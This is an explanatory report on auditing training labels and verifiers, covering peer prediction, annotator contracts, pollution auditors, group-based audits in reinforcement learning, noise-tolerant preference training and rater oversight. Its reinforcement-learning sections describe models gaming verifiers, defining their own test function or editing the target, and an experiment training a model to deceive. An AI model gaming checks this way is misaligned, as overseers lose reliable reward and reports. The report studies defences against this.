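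In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which cut its accuracy from 50.8% to 34.2%. They then scored other answers by peer prediction, using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. This brought its accuracy back to 43.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge worked less well. When the models under evaluation were deceptive and 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, it did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

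Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. But their model gives each participant a single private answer, so it leaves out the low-effort shared signals that make peer prediction fail in Gao and colleagues' proof. AI models share mistakes, and a common misconception could help the expert predict other models' answers as much as the truth would. The experiments are encouraging evidence, but only about models that deceive in the ways the team tested.

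### Contracts for preference annotators

Preference labels make both auditing and payment harder because careful people disagree. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who labels some items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. They calculated how many labels an expert would have to examine to tell a fully careful annotator from one who is careful on only 80% or 90% of items. On three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test needed roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its items had a clear winner.

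One proposal is to ask annotators to label some items twice. Suppose careful people would split 75–25 on every item. An expert would agree 62.5% of the time with a fully careful annotator and 60% of the time with one who is careful on 80% of items, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. If the fully careful annotator gives the same answer twice 95% of the time, the less careful one will do so 86% of the time, a difference of 9 points. In this model, for an annotator who is careful on 90% of items, one repeated item provides as much information about carefulness as roughly 36 expert checks.

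Asking the same source a question again can't expose a fixed bias. Paying for consistency would even encourage one, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer would look more consistent than a careful one. The developer therefore still needs some expert audits or gold questions.

Liu and colleagues then compare a contract that pays a fixed bonus if the annotator's score reaches a threshold with one that raises pay steadily with the score. They measure the shortfall between the developer's result and what it could achieve if it observed quality directly. With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under the steady increase, and no contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Going from 20 checks to 80 would cut the shortfall by about 59% under the bonus and 75% under the steady increase.

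The bonus does worse because it rewards extra effort only near the threshold. An annotator who is confident of passing gains almost nothing by improving, and one who has no hope of passing might as well guess. Earlier research found that a well-placed threshold works extremely well if annotators can choose only between a few fixed levels of effort. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't show which contract is better with only 20 checks. They suggest that a developer with many checks per annotator should raise pay gradually with performance on those checks.

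### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants must have private auditors measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing business. A contracting firm that selects and pays the people who review its labels has a similar conflict of interest.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system with four parts:

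1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, compared with the average of 24,000 that plants paid under the old system.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. The auditors knew the rate, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000.

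Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, and plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from selecting better auditors.

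Duflo and colleagues introduced all parts of the new system together, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The deterrence condition suggests that the accuracy payments weren't enough by themselves. They estimate that proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than the old practice. The gap between the highest and lowest payment was only 17,500 rupees, so an auditor who cared only about this payment would have saved money by cheating, even if certain to end up in the bottom quarter. Auditors presumably also feared losing their licence or future work, and random assignment had removed the reward for pleasing the plant.

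The payments still seem to have helped. When they began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, although other changes at the start of the second year could have contributed. Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat measurements also had an effect of their own. Late in the experiment, the engineers began making unannounced visits to plants under the old system too. These visits did not affect pay and the regulator never saw the results, but auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one of these plants began to report more accurately under the old system.

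## Spending checks on the labels that change the trained model most

Even a developer that deters most bad work will have some wrong labels left, and they don't all do the same damage. If it wants the best model, and not just the cleanest dataset, it should spend each check where it prevents the most harm. For any one label, the expected harm that a check prevents is

(chance that the label is wrong) × (chance that the check catches the error) × (damage to the model if the error stays).

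The first factor favours auditing the careless sources in the invented example, where 2,000 audits find 600 wrong labels. Suppose the developer instead audits 2,000 random labels in the subject the two adversarial sources lie about, and every source supplies 40 labels in that subject. Those 4,000 labels contain about 318 errors, so the audits would find about 159. Auditing the subject is better only if an error there does at least 3.8 times as much damage as one from a careless source. If reviewers recognise 90% of wrong labels elsewhere but only 60% in this subject, an error there has to do at least 5.7 times as much damage.

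A high ratio is plausible because the 40 deliberate errors all push the model the same way, which adds up to a net push of 40 labels. If each of the 278 accidental errors in the subject is equally likely to favour either side, they mostly cancel, typically leaving a net push of about 17 labels.

Damage is usually the hardest of the three factors to estimate, but some training methods let the developer calculate how much a given verdict will change the model.

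### How a verdict affects the model

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for training a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, and a verifier gives each one a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

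If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task. In three training runs on software tasks, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that only 2,365 of 3,840 groups changed the model. About a fifth of those came from tasks with flawed tests.

The developer often has two verifiers, a cheap one that it can run on every answer and a strong one that it can afford to run on only some. A false pass is an answer that the cheap verifier accepts and the strong one rejects. If all the failed answers in a group of K get the same reward, and k answers pass, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* shows that each pass has an advantage of

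√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)).

| Answers that pass, out of 16 | Advantage of each pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

Training strongly reinforces a single false pass among 15 failures because it looks like a rare success. If 11 other answers had also passed, the same answer would score only slightly above average. Catching the false pass in the first case prevents almost seven times as much reinforcement as in the second.

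### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* turns this into a rule for spending a limited number of strong checks:

1. Run the cheap verifier on every answer and count the passes in each group.
2. Set the budget as a fraction of all the passes in the batch, such as one third.
3. Sort the groups that have at least one pass, with the fewest passes first.
4. Audit every pass in the first group, then in the next, for as long as whole groups fit in the budget.
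5. If the next group doesn't fit, audit it with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of passes.

Suppose five groups have 1, 2, 4, 9 and 14 passes, and the budget is a third of the 30 passes, or 10 checks. The first three groups use seven checks. Three remain, so the fourth group gets an audit with probability 3/9.

The paper proves that this order leaves the least total advantage on false passes among rules that audit whole groups, choose them by their number of passes and give every caught false pass the same reward. The proof assumes that the value of a check never rises with the number of passes. This assumption usually held, at least approximately. In 144 calculations on recorded answers, the rule was optimal 123 times and very close to optimal in the rest.

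### Choosing the penalty

A false pass caught in an audit can simply be scored as a failure, as *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) does when training coding agents. If every pass in a group is false, rescoring them gives all the answers the same reward, and the group no longer pushes the model in any direction. False passes in unaudited groups still keep their positive advantages.

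*Audit Where Hacks Pay* uses a harsher correction, the reflected penalty. If a pass earns a and a failure earns b, a caught false pass earns 2b − a, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. In one of the paper's two test environments, a pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so a caught false pass earns −2.5. In a group with four false passes and 12 failures, each false pass has an advantage of 1.68 without an audit, and each failure has −0.56. Applying the reflected penalty to all four false passes changes these to −1.68 and 0.56, so training pushes the model away from the false passes as strongly as it would have pushed the model toward them.

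When the team audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step and scored false passes as failures, 46% of answers near the end of training were false passes. When it selected groups the same way but used the reflected penalty, the figure was 0.04%. Each result comes from one run. In three further runs, the team audited every pass and scored the false ones as failures, but between 1% and 21% of answers were still false passes at the end. One likely reason is that some answers attempt the trick and also solve the problem, so they keep their full reward, which reinforces the trick.

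### Results on programming problems

The main experiment used LeetCode problems, which are short programming exercises. Its weak verifier has a loophole: if an answer defines its own test function, the verifier runs that instead of the real tests. The strong verifier always runs the real tests. The team started with a 4-billion-parameter model that had already learned to exploit the loophole, so that about a quarter of its answers were false passes, and trained it for 40 more steps. Every audit plan below could check up to one third of the passes and used the reflected penalty. The results for each plan come from three runs, and those for training without audits come from one.

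| Which answers the team audited | False passes in the last ten steps | Strong checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| None | 53% | 0 |

Choosing the right groups nearly eliminated false passes with about half as many checks. Part of the reduction in checks occurred because the check budget is a share of the passes, so it shrinks as false passes disappear.

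The plan also did better on the first factor in the formula. In the first five steps, 55–63% of its checks caught a false pass, compared with 44–46% for groups in random order. Few honest answers pass on a hard problem, so a pass there is more likely to be false.

The rule seems to need a minimum number of checks to be useful. With checks on 20% of the passes, it still eliminated nearly all false passes in both runs. With 10%, it left more than 40%, because the corrections in the audited groups were too weak to outweigh the rewards for false passes elsewhere. A developer that can make only a few checks may therefore gain almost nothing from them. In one run, the team made checks on 10% work by roughly tripling the corrections in the audited groups.

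Removing the false passes didn't make the model measurably better at solving the problems. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, similarly found that fixing a leaky reward removed inflated scores but "buys little capability." False passes do more damage in other settings. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against lenient verifiers while an exact verifier scored every answer. In every replication, training on one lenient verifier led to a lower true reward than training on the exact one, and a second lenient verifier did even more damage.

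### Unbiased corrections can be too noisy

In Countdown-Code, the other test environment in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a 3-billion-parameter model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. The team used this environment to compare its rule with methods that aim to reproduce, on average, the effect of a full audit.

One of these methods applies inverse-propensity weighting to single answers. A pass gets a reward of 1.2, and the reflected penalty is −0.8. If the developer audits 28% of passes, a caught false pass gets 1.2 − 2.0/0.28, or about −5.9, to make up for the 72% of false passes that go unpunished. The other method applies the same weighting to the advantages of whole groups. The table compares both methods with auditing the groups with the fewest passes first, measured by the trained models' accuracy on new problems.

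| Method | Difference in accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every pass | 2.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher | 3 |
| Weighted audits of single answers | 6.1–11.8 points lower | 3 |
| Weighted audits of whole groups, all equally likely | 8.0–11.5 points lower | 3 |
| Weighted audits of whole groups, favoring those with few passes | 1.2 points lower | 1 |
| Unweighted audits of whole groups in random order | 5.3 points lower | 1 |

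The first four methods cut false passes to about 2% of answers or less, but unweighted audits in random order left them at 50%. The fewest-passes-first rule used 28% as many checks as the full audit and produced models that were about as accurate.

The weighted group audits have the same average effect as a full audit, so their lower accuracy must come from noise or from how they distribute the checks. Favoring groups with few passes recovered most of the loss, although the team set those audit probabilities using 5,250 strong checks that it didn't count in the budget. The team couldn't identify exactly which part of the randomness lowers accuracy. A plausible explanation is that a model in training changes after every noisy batch, so the noise doesn't average out over the whole dataset as it can in an estimate.

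A developer still needs some random checks to measure how common false passes are, because this rule rarely selects groups with many passes. False passes can also spread into those groups. In LeetCode runs that scored caught false passes as failures, the share of false passes that were in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. Audits that miss a whole kind of false pass leave a similar gap. In the simulated problem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, false passes ended up less common when the audits covered a larger share of them at the start.

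These results come from two small models and 40 training steps, and every run began after the model had learned to cheat. Nobody has yet shown that the rule works for larger models or longer training. The results also depend on the strong verifier being reliable. If it consistently misses some kind of cheating, heavy penalties for everything it catches could push the model toward what it misses. The experiments were possible because the strong verifier was cheap enough to run on everything in both environments. They don't show how the rule would work with costly human reviewers.

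### The case for auditing the groups with the most passes

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), who proposed the weighted group audits in the comparison above, chose the opposite order in a blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch*. According to *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, they studied recorded attempts at software tasks without training a model on them. They wanted to accurately estimate the rewards that a full audit would have given, and they favored groups with more passes to reduce the estimate's variance.

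The two aims can conflict. Suppose a quarter of passes are false, regardless of group. A group of 16 answers with 12 passes then has three false passes on average, while a group with two passes has 0.5.

| Passes in the group | Expected false passes | Advantage of each | Total push toward false passes | Push per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.56 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.68 | 0.14 |

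The larger group has more rewards to correct, so leaving it out adds more uncertainty to the estimate. But auditing it takes 12 checks, and each false pass in it has little effect on the model. For training, a check in the smaller group prevents more than four times as much harm as a check in the larger one.

The aims of getting an accurate estimate and training a better model don't always conflict. In Countdown-Code, the weights that reduced the variance of the group correction also favored groups with few passes. The order of checks that gives the best estimate depends on where the false passes are and what each check costs. A developer should therefore decide whether it wants an estimate or a better model before adopting either rule.

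### Finding influential preference labels

Preference comparisons usually have no strong verifier, and some affect the model more than others. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that reversing a small share of preference labels can sharply lower a reward model's safety score while hardly changing its chat score. Good overall scores therefore can't rule out damage in one sensitive area.

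Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate before training how much a wrong label could matter. Their work concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features. In a simplified model, reversing the label on a pair changes its push on training by

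β × (distance between the two answers' features),

where β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Two nearly identical answers score close to zero, so it hardly matters which one the rater chose. The score doesn't depend on the recorded label, so a dishonest rater can't lower it by choosing the other answer.

The defence removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of reversed labels the developer expects. A gentler version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Both limit how much wrong labels can change the model, but they also discard good data or reduce its weight. If nobody has tampered with the labels, removing 2,000 pairs only makes the model worse.

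A developer with 2,000 checks could audit those pairs instead, keeping the correct labels and fixing the wrong ones. It should also consider each source's error rate, because the score measures how much an error would matter, not how likely one is. The exact formula applies to the simplified model, and Yang and colleagues have only preliminary results for more complex ones.

### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

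A developer can also reduce the damage from errors that its checks miss. DPO normally treats every label as correct. For each pair of answers, it calculates a margin m, which measures how much the model has shifted toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one since training began. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(m).

Suppose raters reverse a random share ε of the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected loss,

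((1 − ε)L − εL′)/(1 − 2ε),

where L is the loss for the recorded label and L′ is the loss for the opposite one. To see why this works, let T be the loss for the true label and F the loss for the false one. The top of the fraction is (1 − ε)T − εF when the recorded label is right, and (1 − ε)F − εT when it is wrong. Averaging these with probabilities 1 − ε and ε cancels F and leaves (1 − 2ε)T. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives T, the loss the developer would have had with perfect labels.

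Random audits can estimate ε. At the 7% error rate in the invented example, the formula gives the recorded label a weight of 1.08 and the opposite label a weight of −0.08. At 40%, the weights are 3 and −2, so random variation in the data has a much larger effect. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

This correction treats every label the same way. Two newer methods use the model's own margins to assess each label separately. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) estimates how strongly each pair appears to be correctly labeled, reversed or tied, and combines three losses accordingly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a reliability between 0 and 1, which stays at 1 unless the model's margin clearly contradicts the label. At a reliability of 0.5 the label has no effect, and at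 0 it is treated as reversed.

Luo and colleagues reversed some of the labels at random in a set of about 20,000 comparisons, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the set with each method. An AI judge compared each model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two models did equally well.

| Method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
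|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Corrected loss, given the true rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The newer methods performed no worse even when 30% of the labels were wrong. They also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed, so some of their advantage is unrelated to the added errors. The original data probably already contained mistakes, and the methods may also produce answers that this particular judge rates highly.

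Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern on a different set of prompts. With 30% of labels reversed, PLC-DPO scored 62% and the next-best method 57%. That test seems to have used only 80 prompts, so a gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

These methods are much better at tolerating errors than at finding them. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. Between a quarter and a half of the flagged labels were wrong, depending on the error rate. The flags are therefore useful for deciding where to audit, but would be a poor reason to punish a rater. Cho and colleagues also warn against treating their method's weights as an audit of the data.

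Close calls limit these methods, as they limit gold questions. Suppose careful raters would split 60–40 on a pair, and its single label has a 50% chance of having been reversed. Luo and colleagues show that even the best method would then be wrong 40% of the time about whether the label was reversed.

Errors that follow a pattern are more serious because the model can learn the pattern as if it were a real preference. Luo and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the wrong labels depended on an irrelevant feature of the answers. On their measure, the error in the learned direction of raters' preferences was 0.591 with ordinary training and 0.566 with RW-DPO. It would have been 0.153 with correct labels.

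Two adversarial sources that lie about the same subject would produce errors that point the same way, and so could AI labelers that share a blind spot. A developer whose training method tolerates scattered careless mistakes can therefore check for them less, and should move those checks to subjects where the errors might all point the same way.

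## Wrong verdicts, and what to do with a source that fails

A developer that finds errors has to decide what to do about the source that made them. A good source can fail a check through bad luck or because the reviewer is mistaken, so a failed check doesn't prove carelessness.

### When most flagged sources are good

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged source is actually good. If a share s of all sources are bad, and the developer flags bad sources with probability t and good ones with probability u, then the share of flagged sources that are good is

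(1 − s)u / ((1 − s)u + st).

Suppose the developer audits 20 labels per source and flags any source with at least four rejected labels. As before, ordinary sources err on 5% of labels and careless ones on 30%. With a perfect reviewer, the developer flags 1.6% of ordinary sources and 89% of careless ones. With a reviewer who misses 20% of wrong labels and rejects 5% of right ones, the developer flags 9.2% of ordinary sources and 84% of careless ones.

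| Share of sources that are careless | Flagged sources that are good, perfect reviewer | Flagged sources that are good, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 17% | 56% |
| 2% | 47% | 84% |
| 1% | 64% | 92% |

Wrongly rejected labels cause most of this damage. An ordinary source gets an average of 19 out of 20 audited labels right, so rejecting 5% of the correct labels adds nearly one rejection per source.

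In a workforce of 10,000 with 1% careless raters, the fallible reviewer's verdicts would flag about 990 people, roughly eleven good raters for each careless one. If an accurate second reviewer re-examined only the rejected labels of those 990, it would take about 4,500 checks, and about half of the raters still flagged would be good. Auditing 20 fresh labels from each of the 990 would take nearly 20,000 checks, still only a tenth of the 200,000 in the first round, and 16% of the raters still flagged would be good.

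### Why reviewers miss rare faults

AISI wants researchers to measure and reduce the biases of auditors who see almost only good work. Psychologists have studied a similar problem, the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Experimenters have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% just by making targets rarer, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

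Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets such as a letter among similar letters or a weapon in simulated baggage. Making targets rarer had no reliable effect on how well people could tell them from everything else, but it made people demand more evidence before reporting one. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

In the standard model of such decisions, a reviewer who misses 10% of bad labels and rejects 10% of good ones might become more reluctant to reject labels, and then miss 35% of bad ones and reject 1.5% of good ones. That reviewer would have about a 61% chance of flagging a careless source in 20 audits, compared with 89% for a perfect reviewer.

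The real effect on label auditors could be smaller. The experiments all involved visual search, and smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias.

Immediate feedback on every item made the shift larger, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. In some classification experiments without feedback, people instead widened a category as examples of it became rare. A reviewer who gets no feedback might therefore start rejecting acceptable labels.

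Inattention also seems to matter. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of 60 people, with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches.

### Planting known faults

One remedy is to plant known faults among a reviewer's ordinary work. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and immediately notifies the screener if they spotted it. Many countries require the system. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

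In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with students searching for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary searches. Adding 50 searches that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the rare targets without increasing false alarms.

But the benefit didn't extend to other kinds of target. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, and every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen planted most often. Their overall detection rate in that experiment rose from 68% to 76%. A developer that plants only factual errors shouldn't expect reviewers to become better at noticing biased safety labels.

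Other evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only remedy that worked, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over double screening. Planted faults also need to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that visible artifacts and implausible scenarios could make the airport system less effective.

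At Becker and colleagues' rate of one planted fault in six items, a developer with 2,000 checks would use about 330 of them on planted faults. These checks also measure how often the reviewer detects faults. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted faults has a detection rate of about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points.

Targeting checks raises the share of reviewed labels that are faulty without adding more checks. In the invented example, 7% of randomly chosen labels are wrong, compared with 30% of labels from careless sources and about 40% of labels that an independent AI labeler disputes. The developer should mix its random checks into the same queue, unmarked, so that reviewers don't relax when they reach them. Planting some labels known to be correct would show whether reviewers have begun to expect too many faults.

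### When experts disagree

Some verdicts are uncertain because experts don't share a standard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often the two pairs' preferences matched.

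The last column of the table gives the estimated number of audits a developer would need to tell a careful source from one that guesses, for each rate at which careful people might agree with the reviewer. The estimates allow a 5% chance of flagging a careful source and a 10% chance of missing one that guesses.

| Preferences included | Agreement between researchers | Audits needed per source |
|---|---|---|
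| Before discussion | 53% | about 2,400 |
| After discussion, with strong confidence | 68% | about 60 |
| The final 92 pairs, with scores at least two points apart | 77% | about 25 |

At 53% agreement, a failed audit is almost no evidence about whether the source was careful. Discussion helped partly because some researchers had misread a proposal the first time. Letting a source explain a rejected label could correct a similar misreading by a reviewer. But much of the improvement came from dropping close calls, and a source that does well on clear cases may still be careless on hard ones.

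### Careless answers and minority views

Sometimes the rater has no settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. The paper also recommends repeating some of each annotator's items.

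Researchers examined 44 cases in one dataset where someone had rated the same exchange at least 15 points differently on separate occasions. They judged that 57% reflected no real preference and 32% were opinions formed on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. Most of the rest looked like misread tasks.

Removing such raters can change what a model learns. In a second dataset, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether this filtering produces a better reward model. The more consistent annotators may have judged more carefully, but someone who calls almost everything harmful will also look consistent. Personal characteristics hardly predicted who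 would be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for inconsistency by background.

Removing a rater is most likely to improve quality when the rater contradicts themselves on repeated items or fails questions that have factual answers. Removing a rater who consistently disagrees with the majority on contested items is more likely to remove a minority view. Suppose a fifth of the audited items are contested, and a careful rater holds the minority view on all of them but errs on only 5% of the rest. If the reviewer always sides with the majority, the rater will appear to err on 24% of labels and has a 74% chance of failing four or more of 20 audits.

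A developer can avoid this by leaving contested items out of raters' scores. It should also check whether raters understand the criteria in the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and each may apply their own reading consistently. In that case, the developer should rewrite the instructions before removing anyone.

### Choosing a response

Let b be the probability that a flagged source is really careless, K the damage it would do if the developer kept it, and R the cost of removing a good source. Keeping the source costs bK on average and removing it costs (1 − b)R, so removal is the better of the two when

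b > R/(R + K).

More checks are worthwhile if they could change the decision and cost less than the loss they prevent.

Suppose a careless source would deliver 250 more wrong labels than an ordinary one, and each wrong label does $4 of damage, so K is $1,000. Suppose also that removing a good source costs $500, including recruitment, training and the harm to the worker. The developer should remove a source only if b is above one third. If 1% of the workforce is careless, b is only 8.5% for a source that the fallible reviewer flags.

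| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the source | $85 |
| Remove it at once | $458 |
| Audit 20 more labels accurately at $2 each, then remove it if four or more are wrong | $56 |

More audits are the best choice here if each costs less than about $3.40. If an expert audit costs $50, the developer would do better to keep the source, perhaps at a lower weight.

Giving a source less weight works well when several sources label each item and their errors are independent. The formula for combining votes gives a source that is right 70% of the time 29% as much weight as one that is right 95% of the time. Reducing the weight is a poor response to sabotage, because the deliberate errors still push the model in the same direction.

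Retraining makes sense when a source's errors come from one misunderstood instruction. If many sources fail the same item, the developer should suspect the instruction or the answer key first.

The developer should also re-check earlier work, since dismissing a source doesn't fix the labels it has already delivered. Suppose a source delivered ten batches of 100 two-option labels and at some point began to guess. The developer can audit eight labels from the fifth batch. Two or more errors suggest that the guessing had already begun, and fewer suggest that it started later. Repeating this check on the middle batch of the remaining range finds the starting point with at most 32 audits, compared with 80 for auditing eight labels from every batch. Each check has about a 5% chance of giving the wrong result, so a few extra audits around the apparent start are worthwhile. The method assumes that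 the source changed only once.

If the developer suspects a source of sabotage, it should audit everything the source delivered in the affected subject, which is only 40 labels in the invented example.

### New accounts and new model versions

Removal prevents less damage if the person comes back. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement includes a screenshot of a dashboard from Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance raters. If half of the careless sources removed return and do the same damage, removal prevents only half of K, and the threshold for removing a source in the example rises from one third to one half.

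A developer can check all new accounts heavily at first and hold back some of their pay until they pass. This reduces what a banned worker gains by starting again, but honest newcomers face the same checks and delayed pay. People can also buy accounts, so the person doing the work may not be the one who earned the account's good record, and established accounts still need random checks.

An AI labeler can change just as suddenly when its provider releases a new version. The developer should record which version produced each label and treat a new version as a new source. It can run the new version on items it has already audited and compare the results with the old version's. At less than a cent per label, 500 items would cost under $5. Suppose the new version gets 15 items wrong that the old one got right, and corrects five of the old one's mistakes. If the two versions were equally accurate,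 a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

High scores on other benchmarks don't guarantee that a new version judges well. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance in Baig and colleagues' study, which measured how often models matched the researchers' preferences. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched them on 60% of pairs. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

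### What raters object to

Working conditions can cause raters' mistakes. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among workers' problems. A small survey by a union can't establish how common these conditions are across the industry, but its findings are a reason to check deadlines and training before blaming a rater.

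European workers have described similar uncertainty. According to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, researchers who interviewed 137 of them found that algorithms decide who gets tasks and sometimes what they earn, often in ways workers can't understand. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) criticises label buyers for mentioning workers mainly to blame them for bad data, and argues that this also wastes what those workers know about the dataset.

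On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five formal complaints against Scale AI over its monitoring of raters, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb alleges that the company tracks raters invasively and forces them to undergo biometric identity checks to earn money. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, 2026). It said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and ensure accurate pay. Regulators haven't ruled yet.

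Scale's own notice describes a separate screen-monitoring tool. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the tool takes an image about once a minute on monitored projects and can capture other tabs and personal notifications. Scale says it normally deletes the images after seven days. Raters can refuse monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it. Automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image.

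Checking so often makes false alarms likely even with a very accurate detector. A full-time rater would generate about 120,000 images in a year. If the detector wrongly flagged severe cheating in one image in 100,000, and its errors were independent, the rater would have about a 70% chance of being falsely accused at least once that year. A person should therefore review each detection before the rater loses any pay.

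Raters also need a way to appeal, and to use it they need to know what they supposedly did wrong. On OpenAI's projects, contractors have lost their jobs for using AI, and reviewers are not allowed to reveal which signs they used to detect it. A developer can keep those signs secret and still show raters the labels it rejected, explain the standard and have a different reviewer hear the appeal. The outcomes of appeals would also help the developer find reviewers who often reject good work.
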